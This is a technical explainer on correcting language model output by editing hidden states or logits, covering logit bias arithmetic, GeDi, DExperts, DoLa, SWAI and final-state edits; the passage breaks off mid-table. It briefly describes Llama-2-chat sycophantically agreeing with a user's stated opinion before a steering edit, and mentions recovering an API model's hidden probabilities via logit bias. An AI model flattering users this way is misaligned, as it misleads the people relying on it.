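# Correcting a Language Model's Output by Editing Its Hidden States or Its Logits, and Why Editing Every Token Can Break the Text

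## How a model produces a token, and where the process can be edited

A large language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule then picks one. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on IBM's open-source steering toolkit, sorts methods for changing a model's output by what they edit: the prompt, the model's weights or architecture, the internal vectors it computes as it runs (hidden states), or the decoding step that turns logits into text. Edits to hidden states or logits leave the prompt and the weights unchanged, and a developer can turn them on or off for each request. An edit's effect depends on where it falls in the order of computation.

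### From one token to the next

Most current chat models are decoder-only transformers, which pass every token through the same stack of layers. Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the software splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's first hidden state. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) uses Qwen3-14B, which has 151,936 vocabulary entries and 5,120 numbers in each token's vector.

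Each layer then changes the hidden state in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. An attention block collects information from the current and earlier positions and adds its result to the hidden state. A feed-forward block works on the sum at that one position and adds its own result. For the hidden state h_i at position i:

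m_i = h_i + Attention(h_1, …, h_i)

new h_i = m_i + FeedForward(m_i)

Both blocks add their output to the hidden state without overwriting it, so the hidden state, also called the residual stream, is a running sum of everything the layers have added so far. In modern models, each block first normalises its input to control the size of the numbers. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead.

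After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column per vocabulary entry. The product is the list of logits, one score z_v for every token v:

z = Norm(h) W_U

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Suppose each city name is a single token, "Sydney" has a logit of 4, "Canberra" 3 and "Melbourne" 2, and every other token has a logit low enough to ignore. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, so it gives "Sydney", which is wrong. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it gives "Canberra" about one time in four. Either way, the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation with that token as the next input.

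The unembedding matrix can also be applied to the hidden state after a middle layer. Multiplying that state by W_U shows which tokens it would already make likely, a technique called the "logit lens". *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) used it to follow right and wrong answers to a truthfulness test through the layers. Both had low probabilities at first and began to climb at the same layer. So in the early layers of those models, the logit lens may not yet show whether "Canberra" or "Sydney" is ahead.

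### Keys, values and the cache

Attention is the only part of the computation in which one position affects another. An attention block contains several heads, and each head multiplies the (normalised) hidden states by three learned matrices. At the current position i this gives a query, q_i = h_i W_Q. Every position j up to and including i has a key, k_j = h_j W_K, and a value, v_j = h_j W_V. The head compares the query with each key and uses the result to weight the values:

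weight_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

output_i = Σ_j weight_ij v_j

Here d is the length of a key. A position's key determines how much attention it receives, and its value determines what it contributes. Editing a hidden state can therefore change both in every later layer.

A position has no access to later tokens, so its keys and values stay the same however the text continues. The model can compute them once and store them in the key-value cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, calculate the cache's size for a model of the Llama-3.1-70B type, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per key or value. At two bytes per number, each token takes about 320 KiB, and a context of 128,000 tokens takes roughly 40 GiB.

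Generation with a cache has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all prompt tokens in parallel, stores their keys and values at every layer, and produces the first output token from the last prompt position. In decoding, it processes one new token per step. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes a decoding step as a function that takes the newest token and the existing cache, and returns the next token and one addition to the cache. The step uses no other information about the earlier text. If an edit has changed a stored key or value, later steps use the changed version, because the model doesn't recompute it.

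The hidden state at each token produces the logits for the next token. An edit at the prompt's final word, "is", can therefore affect whether the model writes "Sydney" or "Canberra". An edit at "Sydney" is too late to affect that choice, though it can still change the rest of the sentence.

### The stages at which an edit can act

The simplest edit to a hidden state is addition:

h ← h + αv

The steering vector v is a fixed direction meant to push the output towards some property, and α is the steering strength. Contrastive activation addition, a common method for computing v, runs the model on pairs of examples that do and do not show the property, then takes the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. Miehling and colleagues demonstrate it on Llama-2-7B-chat with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They multiply the vector by −10 and add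 it at layer 15. In their example, the unedited model's reply agrees with a user who has stated her opinion, and the edited model's reply says there is no consensus.

Other edits replace the hidden state instead of adding to it, or compute the change from the hidden state. Sanchez computes the change with an adapter, a small trained network that takes in the hidden state and returns a correction. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the output of individual attention heads within a layer, before the model adds it to the running sum.

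All of these can act early, in the middle or late in the stack. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) makes its edit at layer 40, halfway through the network, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) makes its edit about two-thirds of the way up. Both are earlier-layer edits, because further layers process the changed vector. Sanchez's adapter makes a final-state edit, because it sits between the last layer and the unembedding matrix, where no attention or feed-forward block processes the result. A developer can also leave the hidden states alone and change the logits, which are computed after them. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes two older methods of this sort, GeDi and DExperts, which use auxiliary models to raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others at each decoding step.

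### The tokens that an edit can cover

The choice of stage leaves open the choice of positions. The usual sets differ in the phase during which the edit is active:

| Positions edited | In prefill | In decoding |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | Every position | None |
| Last prompt token | Final position only | None |
| All generated tokens | None | Every step |
| All tokens | Every position | Every step |
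| Selected tokens | Positions that meet some rule | Steps that meet some rule |

Dense editing acts at every generated token, and sparse editing at only some of them. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), earlier steering methods mostly act at a single position, such as the last input token, or apply the same strength at every position they edit. A rule for selecting tokens can be simple. Two of the three methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) measure how far each hidden state already points in the wanted direction and edit only the states that fall below a threshold.

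Labels vary between papers, and the boundary between prompt and answer causes most of the confusion. The hidden state of the last prompt token determines the first word of the answer, so an edit that begins with the first decoding step cannot change that word. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) starts its edits at the last prompt token and stops after a short span. It points out that such a brief edit can still affect later tokens in two ways, through the changed vectors they attend to and through the changed text itself.

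Editing logits affects the output only when the token they predict has not yet been chosen. The prompt's tokens are already fixed, so changing the logits for them has no effect.

### What counts as a correction

"Correcting an output" can mean two different tasks. In the first, the model has to select a particular right answer. The natural measure for this is the selection margin, which is the logit of the wanted token minus the logit of its strongest competitor. In the example above, the margin of "Canberra" is 3 − 4 = −1, and a correction has to bring it above zero. For answers longer than one token, the steps have to be combined. Zhang and colleagues average the margin over the answer's tokens. Sanchez adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a true statement and subtracts the total for the most probable of several false ones. For the statement that mainland China censors discussion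 of the Tiananmen massacre, Qwen3-8B-Base had a margin of −17.56, so it ranked a falsehood well above the truth. This kind of margin only compares sentences that the experimenter supplied, and Sanchez grants that reversing the ranking does not guarantee that the model would generate the true sentence on its own.

The second job is to change a property of a whole text, such as its toxicity, warmth or honesty. Thousands of different texts could meet such a goal, so no single token is the right one. Herbster and colleagues instruct a model to be deceptive or dismissive, then test whether edits restore honesty or compassion over a full reply. Some targets lie between the two jobs. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks for replies that are in lowercase or that end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". The hidden-state methods it tested had some success with lowercase but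 none with the fixed ending on any of three models, although a plain instruction in the prompt worked.

The measures that recur in this literature are these:

- Accuracy is the share of answers that match a reference, or of questions on which the right option gets the highest probability.
- A trait score rates how strongly a text shows the wanted property, often from 0 to 100.
- Perplexity is e^H, where H is the average negative log-probability per token that some model assigns to the text. Lower means more predictable.
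- Repetition of n-grams is the share of word or token sequences of length n, often four, that have already occurred.
- Judgement by another model means that a second language model reads the text and scores it, or picks the better of two.

None of these measures is enough alone. Perplexity can be low for a text that repeats one phrase over and over, since each repeat makes the next easier to predict, so it is worth counting n-grams as well. A judge's score depends on what the judge rates. Herbster and colleagues define "coherence" as fluency, structure and grammaticality, whereas in the stricter sense it means that the text makes sense as a whole. A well-formed reply that wanders off the subject could presumably still score well under their definition. They choose the settings with the highest trait score among those that keep at least 90% of the normally instructed model's coherence score.

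An edit can also improve the measure it targets while making another worse. Cai and colleagues used edits to shorten the reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. One method shortened it by 22.8%, the most of any hidden-state edit on that model, but the share of correct answers fell from 50.6% to 33.8%.

Anyone who edits a running model therefore has to choose which stage and which tokens to edit. An edit can affect the output only by changing the logits, so it's not obvious what changing the hidden states can achieve that changing the logits directly cannot. The choice of tokens may determine whether the text stays coherent. Sanchez's adapter produced incoherent text when applied at all positions and coherent text when applied only at the current position, though the evidence for the coherent text is replies to three questions.

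## Editing the logits

A logit edit leaves the model's own computation alone and changes only the scores at the end of it. At each decoding step it adds a vector b, with one number per vocabulary entry, before softmax:

z' = z + b

Methods differ mainly in where b comes from. A developer can set it by hand or compute it from a second model, the same model's earlier layers, or word counts.

### How a bias changes the odds

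Suppose the edit adds b to the logit of one token, w, and leaves the rest as they are. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, so the edit multiplies the odds of w against any other token u by e^b:

p'(w) / p'(u) = e^b · p(w) / p(u)

The other tokens keep their odds against one another. They lose probability only because the total has to stay at one, and the new probability of w is therefore:

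p'(w) = e^b p(w) / (1 − p(w) + e^b p(w))

In the example of the Australian capital, a bias of 1.5 on "Canberra" has this effect:

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability before | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Logit after | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Probability after | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" rise from 0.37 to 1.65, a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. "Sydney" remains 7.4 times as likely as "Melbourne". The selection margin goes from −1 to +0.5, so greedy decoding now gives the right answer. Any bias above 1 would have been enough. Adding the same number to all three logits would not have changed the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

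*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post by Latitude, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon, reports probabilities that we can use to check the formula on a real model. When the prompt asked for the capital of France, GPT-3 gave the token " Paris" (with a leading space) a probability of 0.41. With a bias of −1 on that token, the formula predicts 0.21, and GPT-3 returned 0.20. " Paris" was still the most likely token, so the answer stayed the same. The small gap may come from the service itself, since *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) found that OpenAI's models could return slightly different probabilities for the same query.

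The formula can also recover a token's original probability from its biased one. Some services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. A user can move any other token into that list with a large bias, read its biased probability, and remove the effect of the bias. Finlayson and colleagues used this method to recover the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

### Fixed biases and bans

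OpenAI's interface accepts a bias between −100 and 100 for each token that a developer lists. A bias of −100 divides the token's odds by about 10^43, which effectively bans the token. Smaller values need tuning. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a recipe site whose text should include the word "microwave". A bias of 1 often failed to produce the word, 5 worked, and 10 produced it too often. This is unsurprising because a token with a probability of 0.1% rises to 0.3% with a bias of 1, to 13% with 5 and to 96% with 10, and the bias applies at every step.

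A fixed bias acts on tokens, and the same word can be written with different tokens. The example on OpenAI's page bans "time" with two entries, one with a leading space and one without. Latitude let players ban words from their stories and had to search the vocabulary for every variant. In its example, with a bias of −10 on " Paris", GPT-3 wrote " paris", which it builds from the tokens " par" and "is". When Latitude penalised " par" as well, the answer became "France is a country". To ban a word made of several tokens, Latitude lowered the score of the first one, which sometimes blocked harmless words that begin with the same token.

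Latitude has since withdrawn the feature. According to its *AI Dungeon Guidebook*, newer models did not support logit bias, so the bans had no effect on them, and the company now recommends written instructions instead. OpenAI's current reference still documents the parameter but says its exact effect varies by model.

### Biases from a second model

A fixed bias b is the same in every context. Two methods from 2020 and 2021 instead use smaller language models to recompute b at each step, so that it depends on the text so far.

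Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained a model of 345 million parameters on labelled text, with a code at the start of each text for its class, such as positive or negative. At each step this model gives every candidate token two probabilities, one under each code. Bayes' rule turns them into the probability that the text would belong to the wanted class c if it continued with token v. GeDi multiplies the main model's probability by this class probability raised to a power ω, which in terms of logits means:

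b_v = ω log P(c | text so far, v)

The small model scores the entire vocabulary in two passes, one for each code, while an ordinary classifier would need one pass per candidate token. Guiding GPT-2 XL this way took 0.095 seconds per token, against 0.060 without guidance. PPLM, an older method that repeatedly adjusts hidden states with a classifier's gradients, took 3.1 seconds. Comparing the two codes also removes what they have in common. A small model trained on film reviews gives film vocabulary a high probability under both codes, so the comparison largely cancels this preference. Krause and colleagues could therefore use such a model to control the tone of continuations of books.

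Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small models: an "expert" trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text. The edit is the difference between their logits, times a strength α:

z' = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

This multiplies each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α before rescaling. With α = 2, a token that is twice as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert has its probability multiplied by four.

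Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts, sampling 25 continuations for each. Without an edit, an automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts. GeDi lowered this share to 22% and DExperts to 13%. Perplexity, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, rose from 25.5 to 60.0 with GeDi and to 32.4 with DExperts. Human raters found DExperts as fluent as the unedited model. With an expert and an anti-expert trained on only about 650 comments, DExperts reached roughly GeDi's level of toxicity. On a GPT-3 model, Liu and colleagues could see only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step, but DExperts still cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52% to 11%.

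### A contrast between layers

GeDi and DExperts need labelled text and extra models. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead used the logit lens to take the reference scores from an earlier layer of the same model. They observed that in LLaMA-7B, predictions of names and dates kept changing in the last few layers, while predictions of easy words settled around the middle. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability in all the layers, while the right answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the higher ones. Subtracting the early layer's scores from the final ones should therefore favour "Olympia".

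At each step, DoLa compares the final layer's probabilities, q_N, with those of several candidate layers and picks the layer M whose distribution differs most. It then gives each token v the score log q_N(v) − log q_M(v). Since log q_N(v) is the token's logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, this is a logit edit with b_v = −log q_M(v). DoLa discards every token whose final-layer probability is below a tenth of the top token's. It uses the hidden states without changing them.

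On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the combined score for truth and informativeness by 12 to 17 points across four sizes of LLaMA. Later tests on newer models are less encouraging. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The combined score rose from 37.3 to 52.6, but only because the model gave more informative answers. The share of truthful answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1%. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose by less than half a point, and on a third it fell by two points.

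Yu and colleagues also found a likely reason. The early layer's distribution was almost uniform, with an average entropy of 11.75 against 1.37 for the full model. If q_M is the same for every token, so is b, and a constant b has no effect. They were proposing a rival method, but they tuned DoLa separately for each benchmark. *DeCoRe* (2024), which also proposes a rival method, reports similar results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Among the TruthfulQA questions that the model answered, 60.0% of replies were both true and informative without DoLa, and 59.7% or 58.9% with it, depending on which layers it used. This comparison is only rough, because the model didn't answer the same set of questions each time.

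A token's probability can rise through the layers because the model is retrieving a fact or because it is growing more confident in a mistake. Huang (2026) writes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that "layer disagreement is not a factuality label". Similarly, decoders that compare predictions with and without a supplied passage may promote a wrong date if the passage contains one. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) says that contrasting layers at every token can spoil simple predictions, and contrasts them only at some steps.

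### Biases from word counts

SWAI, the method in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, dispenses with auxiliary models and takes b from a table of word statistics. The first three steps happen once, before any text is generated:

1. For a target class, such as news articles at an elementary reading level, count how often each token v occurs in texts of that class, c(v), and in texts of all the other classes, c°(v). The total token counts are N and N°.
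2. Compute how much higher the token's odds are in the target class, on a log scale. A small amount a_v, which is 1% of the token's overall count, stabilises the result for rare tokens, and A is the sum of these amounts:

   s(v) = log [(c(v) + a_v) / (N + A − c(v) − a_v)] − log [(c°(v) + a_v) / (N° + A − c°(v) − a_v)]

3. Divide s(v) by its estimated standard error, √(1/(c(v) + a_v) + 1/(c°(v) + a_v)), to get a z-score.
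4. During generation, take the 100 tokens with the highest logits at each step, and from these select the 50 with the highest z-scores.
5. Add 1.5 to the logits of those 50 tokens, leave all the others unchanged, and sample.

The z-score keeps rare tokens from dominating. Suppose one token occurs 300 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary text and 200 times in 200,000 tokens of other text, and a second token occurs 3 times and 2 times, respectively. Both have a log-odds score of about 1.1, but their z-scores are about 12 and 1.2. In the actual table, " people" and " very" rank high for elementary texts, and "Thanks" ranks first for polite requests.

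The bias of 1.5 multiplies the odds of each favoured token against each unfavoured one by 4.5. If the favoured half held 20% of the probability before, it holds 53% afterwards. The relative probabilities of the tokens within that half don't change.

The main experiments used base versions of Llama, which have had no training in following instructions. In one task the model rewrote news articles at one of three reading levels, and in the other it rewrote requests to be polite, neutral or impolite. GPT-4o judged which class each text belonged to. For Llama 3.1 8B the results were:

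| Method | Reading level: accuracy | Reading level: perplexity | Politeness: accuracy | Politeness: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 11.99 | 56.7% | 18.58 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.88 | 22.1% | 51.97 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.12 | 68.8% | 15.62 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.88 | 77.2% | 25.92 |

On reading level, SWAI was far more accurate and its text was more predictable. On politeness, it was also more accurate, but its text was less predictable, with perplexity 40% higher than with prompting. On toxicity, its lead over DExperts was small (78.3% against 76.9%).

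These comparisons need some caution. With three reading levels, random guessing gives about 33%, so prompting barely worked, and a model trained to follow instructions would presumably have been a harder baseline to beat. The 84.5% is the best result among the four bias strengths tried, while a bias of 1.0 gave 64.7%. The main tables compare SWAI only with prompting and other logit methods, not with hidden-state steering, so they don't show whether it is better to edit logits or hidden states.

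There is stronger evidence that the word statistics themselves cause the effect. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. When the target was elementary text but the bias came from the table for advanced text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The judge could have relied on length, since the limit was 650 tokens for elementary texts and 1,000 for advanced ones, but the ablation kept the generation settings fixed and accuracy still fell sharply. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts, which is well above chance but below GPT-4o's figure. The annotators' percentages suggest that each read only 17 texts per level.

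### Why the edit should stay among plausible tokens

SWAI, DExperts and DoLa all restrict the edit to tokens that are already likely under the unedited model. Without such a limit, contrasting two sets of scores can favor a very unlikely token. Suppose DoLa is comparing the model's final layer with an early one, and the right token has a probability of 0.9 in the final layer and 0.6 in the early layer, a ratio of 1.5. A stray token with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion, respectively, has a ratio of 1,000, so DoLa's formula alone would select it, even though probabilities that small are mostly noise. DoLa prevents this by removing very unlikely tokens before the comparison.

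A constant bias carries a milder version of the same risk. At any given point, tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary make no sense. Each is very unlikely, but together they may hold, say, 2% of the probability. If a style bias of 1.5 raised all of them, their share would grow to about 8%, or one token in twelve, and a single nonsensical token can ruin a sentence. Samplers often discard unlikely tokens, and it matters whether they do so before or after the edit. DExperts discards them before the edit, using the base model's probabilities, so the edit cannot bring them back. GeDi also filters tokens, but it ranks them by how well they fit the wanted class. That may partly explain its high perplexity in Liu and colleagues' test, although its auxiliary model was also different.

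Because of this restriction, these methods can't select the right answer, or at least don't make it more likely, if it isn't among the model's top candidates. In the example above, "Canberra" would survive DoLa's cut because it has more than a third of the probability of "Sydney", but an answer with a twentieth of the probability of "Sydney" would be removed.

The restriction also doesn't guarantee coherence, because it checks one token at a time. In a sample of SWAI's elementary writing about the Amazon, a statement that rainforest doesn't exist only in Africa is followed by "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa." Each word is plausible in its place, but the passage makes no sense. A small base model may well write such passages without any edit, but a per-token filter doesn't prevent them.

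### What a logit edit can and cannot change

Logit edits are the most direct way to control exact wording. None of the hidden-state methods that Cai and colleagues tested got the model to end its replies with "Hope this helps!". A short program could detect when a reply was ending and then force that sentence by adding a large bias to each of its tokens in turn. It would need access only to the logits or to a bias parameter.

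At a single step, a logit edit can produce exactly any set of next-token probabilities p* that are all above zero, by adding b_v = log p*(v) − z_v to each token's logit z_v. The difficulty is knowing which b to use. To put "Canberra" ahead of "Sydney", the developer or some auxiliary method must already have evidence that Canberra is right.

The edit also comes after the model has computed and cached everything for the current position, so it can influence later text only by changing which token is selected. An edit that leaves the selected token unchanged has no effect on the rest of the text. When the edit does change the token, the model processes the new one as usual, and the cache holds what the unedited model would have computed for the same text.

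A logit edit therefore can't directly damage the stored context or repair it. If the cache holds a wrong interpretation of the question, a bias may correct one word, but the error stays in the cache and affects the next word. Similarly, the bans on " Paris" and " par" blocked two ways of spelling the answer but didn't change what GPT-3 had computed about France. Huang notes that once a model has generated the wrong person's name, adjusting the scores of the words that follow may only produce a fluent sentence about that person. To correct the error, the decoder has to return to a point before the name, or the model has to receive new evidence.

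## Editing the last hidden state, and why this is a restricted logit edit

A final-state edit changes a hidden state that no later layer processes, so it can affect the output only through the current step's logits. A little algebra shows which logit changes it can make.

### The edit written as a bias

Let s be the final hidden state after the last normalisation, so that z = s W_U. An edit that adds a vector d to s gives:

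z' = (s + d) W_U = z + d W_U

(Papers that define W_U with its rows and columns swapped write the last term as W_U d.) The term d W_U has one number per vocabulary entry, so it is a bias vector b like those in the previous section. The column of W_U for token v is its unembedding vector, w_v, and the edit changes the token's logit by the dot product d · w_v. The logit rises if d points in roughly the same direction as w_v and falls if d points away from it.

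The relation holds however the developer computes the edit, because replacing s with another vector s' is the same as adding d = s' − s. If d is fixed, the edit is a fixed logit bias, and multiplying d by W_U shows which words it favours. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compares last-layer steering vectors for reasoning with the unembedding vectors in this way, and the closest matches include opening words such as "To" and "Step". If d depends on s, as with Sanchez's adapter, the bias changes with the text.

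However, most logit edits have no matching hidden-state edit d. In Qwen3-14B, a logit edit can set 151,936 numbers independently, but d has only 5,120, so the possible biases d W_U span at most 5,120 dimensions, about 3% of the total. In GPT-2, d has 768 dimensions for 50,257 tokens, or 1.5%.

The same limit applies to the unedited model. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this limit the softmax bottleneck and proved that if the hidden dimension is too small, there is always some context for which the model cannot produce the true next-token probabilities. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives a more concrete version, which is that a matrix with one row of logits per prompt never has a rank above the hidden dimension, however many prompts we run. Finlayson and colleagues used the limit to estimate that GPT-3.5-turbo has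 a hidden dimension of about 4,096, working from full probability lists they recovered through OpenAI's interface.

The restriction matters little if the aim is only to put one token first. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that it leaves greedy decoding unaffected in theory. But if a token's unembedding vector lies exactly halfway between those of two others, its logit is always the average of theirs, so it can't exceed both. According to *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022), tokens that can never rank first are possible but rare. Editing the final state is less precise than editing the logits directly, because it usually can't raise one token's logit without also changing others.

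### An example with two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with these unembedding vectors:

- "Paris": (2, 0)
- "Lyon": (1.5, 1)
- "the": (0, 1)

The prompt is a request for the capital of France, and the normalised final state is (1, 1.2). This state gives logits of 2.0 for "Paris", 2.7 for "Lyon" and 1.2 for "the". Greedy decoding therefore gives "Lyon", and the selection margin of "Paris" is −0.7.

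The obvious correction is to move the state along the unembedding vector of "Paris", which means increasing the state's first number. Each unit adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" but also 1.5 to the logit of "Lyon", because their unembedding vectors point in similar directions. The gap shrinks by only 0.5 per unit, so the state has to move 1.4 units before the two logits tie at 4.8.

It is more efficient to push along the difference of the two vectors, (2, 0) − (1.5, 1) = (0.5, −1). An edit d changes the margin by d · (w_Paris − w_Lyon), so this direction closes the gap with the shortest possible edit. "Paris" rises while "Lyon" falls, and they tie at 2.56 each. The table compares both edits with a plain logit bias:

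| Edit that produces a tie | Distance moved | Paris | Lyon | the | Probability of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no tie yet) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 13% |
| Along "Paris" | 1.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.3% |
| Along "Paris" minus "Lyon" | 0.63 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 6.8% |
| Logit bias of 0.7 on "Paris" | – | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 10% |

The push along "Paris" nearly eliminates "the", which had nothing to do with the mistake. The probability of "Lyon" rises slightly at first, from 0.581 to 0.584, before it falls. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this pattern is typical in a simplified model without normalisation. As the steering strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls, and only the tokens that gain the most per unit of strength keep rising.

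With three tokens, a state edit can reproduce the logit bias in the last row. Adding (0, −0.7) lowers "Lyon" and "the" by 0.7 each and leaves "Paris" unchanged, which gives the same probabilities as raising "Paris" by 0.7. A fourth token, "Rome", with the vector (1, 0), makes an exact match impossible. The edit also leaves the logit of "Rome" unchanged, so the odds of "Rome" against "Lyon" double, just as they do for "Paris", and no other d gives the first three tokens the right changes. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of such extra tokens.

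The side effects may sometimes be useful. Latitude had to list every spelling of a banned word, but the spellings of one word presumably have similar unembedding vectors, so a single d could lower all their logits. It would probably also lower the logits of some related words that the developer wanted to keep.

### What the final normalisation changes

A developer can also apply the edit one step earlier, to the output h of the last layer before its normalisation. With RMSNorm, s = g ⊙ h / r(h), where r(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h, g is the learned scale and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Adding d to h then gives:

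z' = [r(h) / r(h + d)] z + [(g ⊙ d) / r(h + d)] W_U

The first term is the original logits, all multiplied by the same factor, which is below one if the edit lengthens the vector. The second term is a bias of the kind derived above. The total change is still a hidden-sized vector times W_U, so the dimension limit is the same. But the bias now depends on h even when d is fixed, and the same steering vector has less effect on a long hidden state than on a short one.

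A very strong edit before the normalisation removes nearly all of the prompt's influence on the next token. As d grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second levels off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as steering at any layer gets stronger, the logits converge to Norm(v) W_U, the logits of the steering vector alone, so every prompt gets the same next-token probabilities. The bias from an edit after the normalisation instead grows without limit, in proportion to the edit's strength, and nearly all the probability ends up on the token that d favours most.

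An edit before the normalisation can also change the model's confidence without changing which token ranks first. If the hidden states in the example had a third number, with zero weight for all three tokens, a large edit to that number could double the length of the vector. The normalisation would then halve all three logits, to 1.0, 1.35 and 0.6. "Lyon" would stay first, but its probability would drop from 58% to 46%. The same edit after the normalisation would not change the logits.

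Real models use this mechanism. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small's final state have almost no direct effect on the logits. Some neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into those directions. They lengthen the vector, so the normalisation scales the logits down, with little effect on which token ranks first. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this explanation, because removing the same neurons had almost no effect in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm.

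The normalisation fixes the length of the vector before the learned scale, so its possible outputs lie on a sphere. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) show in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that W_U stretches this sphere into an ellipse in the space of logits, and that the ellipse is distinctive enough to identify the model. An edit before the normalisation can only move the logits to another point on the ellipse, while an edit after it can move them off the ellipse, to combinations that no hidden state of the unedited model could produce.

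### Readable answers that the model does not select

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) is the most detailed test of final-state edits. It examines why a model answers a factual question wrongly when its middle layers seem to contain the right answer, and whether editing the last hidden state is enough to make the model give that answer.

The experiments used PopQA, a set of questions about people, books, places and the like, to test eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Each model answered the same 500 questions, with three solved examples in the prompt so that its response would begin with the answer. The models answered 14% to 28% correctly. A question counted as a failure if the first token of the reference answer didn't have the highest logit among tokens that contain a letter or digit. Each model had between 358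 and 426 failures.

For each failure, Ruscio and Thompson checked whether they could decode the right first token from the middle layers. For a question about where someone was born, for example, the right city had to score higher there than up to eight cities that answer other birthplace questions. By this test, the logit lens decoded the right token in 23% to 42% of the failures. Two other decoders, fitted on separate questions, did so in 33% to 43% and 27% to 31%. A control decoder trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%, so the result isn't just a product of the training procedure.

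These percentages describe groups of questions better than individual ones. The three decoders often disagreed about which answers were readable, agreeing on only 10% to 16% of the failures. Ruscio and Thompson therefore treat readability as a fact about a particular decoder and don't claim that the model "knows" the answer.

### Raising the right answer to its usual level

The edit itself resembles the push along "Paris". Let u_a be the unembedding vector of the right token, scaled to length one. The dot product π = s · u_a measures how far the state already points towards that token, which Ruscio and Thompson call the answer's support. They looked at the questions that each model got right, took the median support of the right token as a target T, and gave every failed question the same level:

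s' = s + (T − π) u_a

In all eight models, this put the right token first in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures. Random edits of the same length did so in at most 0.6%. This shows that the direction of the edit matters, but random edits are a weak baseline because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to every unembedding vector and hardly changes any margin.

Another edit left the right token alone and set the support of its strongest competitor to the median for competitors in successful answers. This worked in only 2.6% to 7.6% of failures. In these runs, the edit could raise a competitor that was already below the median, and even lowering the competitor may let a third token win. Applying both edits raised the success rate by 1.0 to 7.9 points over raising the right token's support alone.

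The results for five newer base models, from the Qwen3 family, were weaker. The table gives the effect of raising the answer's support, with the failed questions as the denominator throughout:

| Model | Failures | Right first token | Original competitor predicted to stay ahead | Right full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 358 | 84.9% | 15.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 423 | 83.0% | 16.1% | 30.5% |
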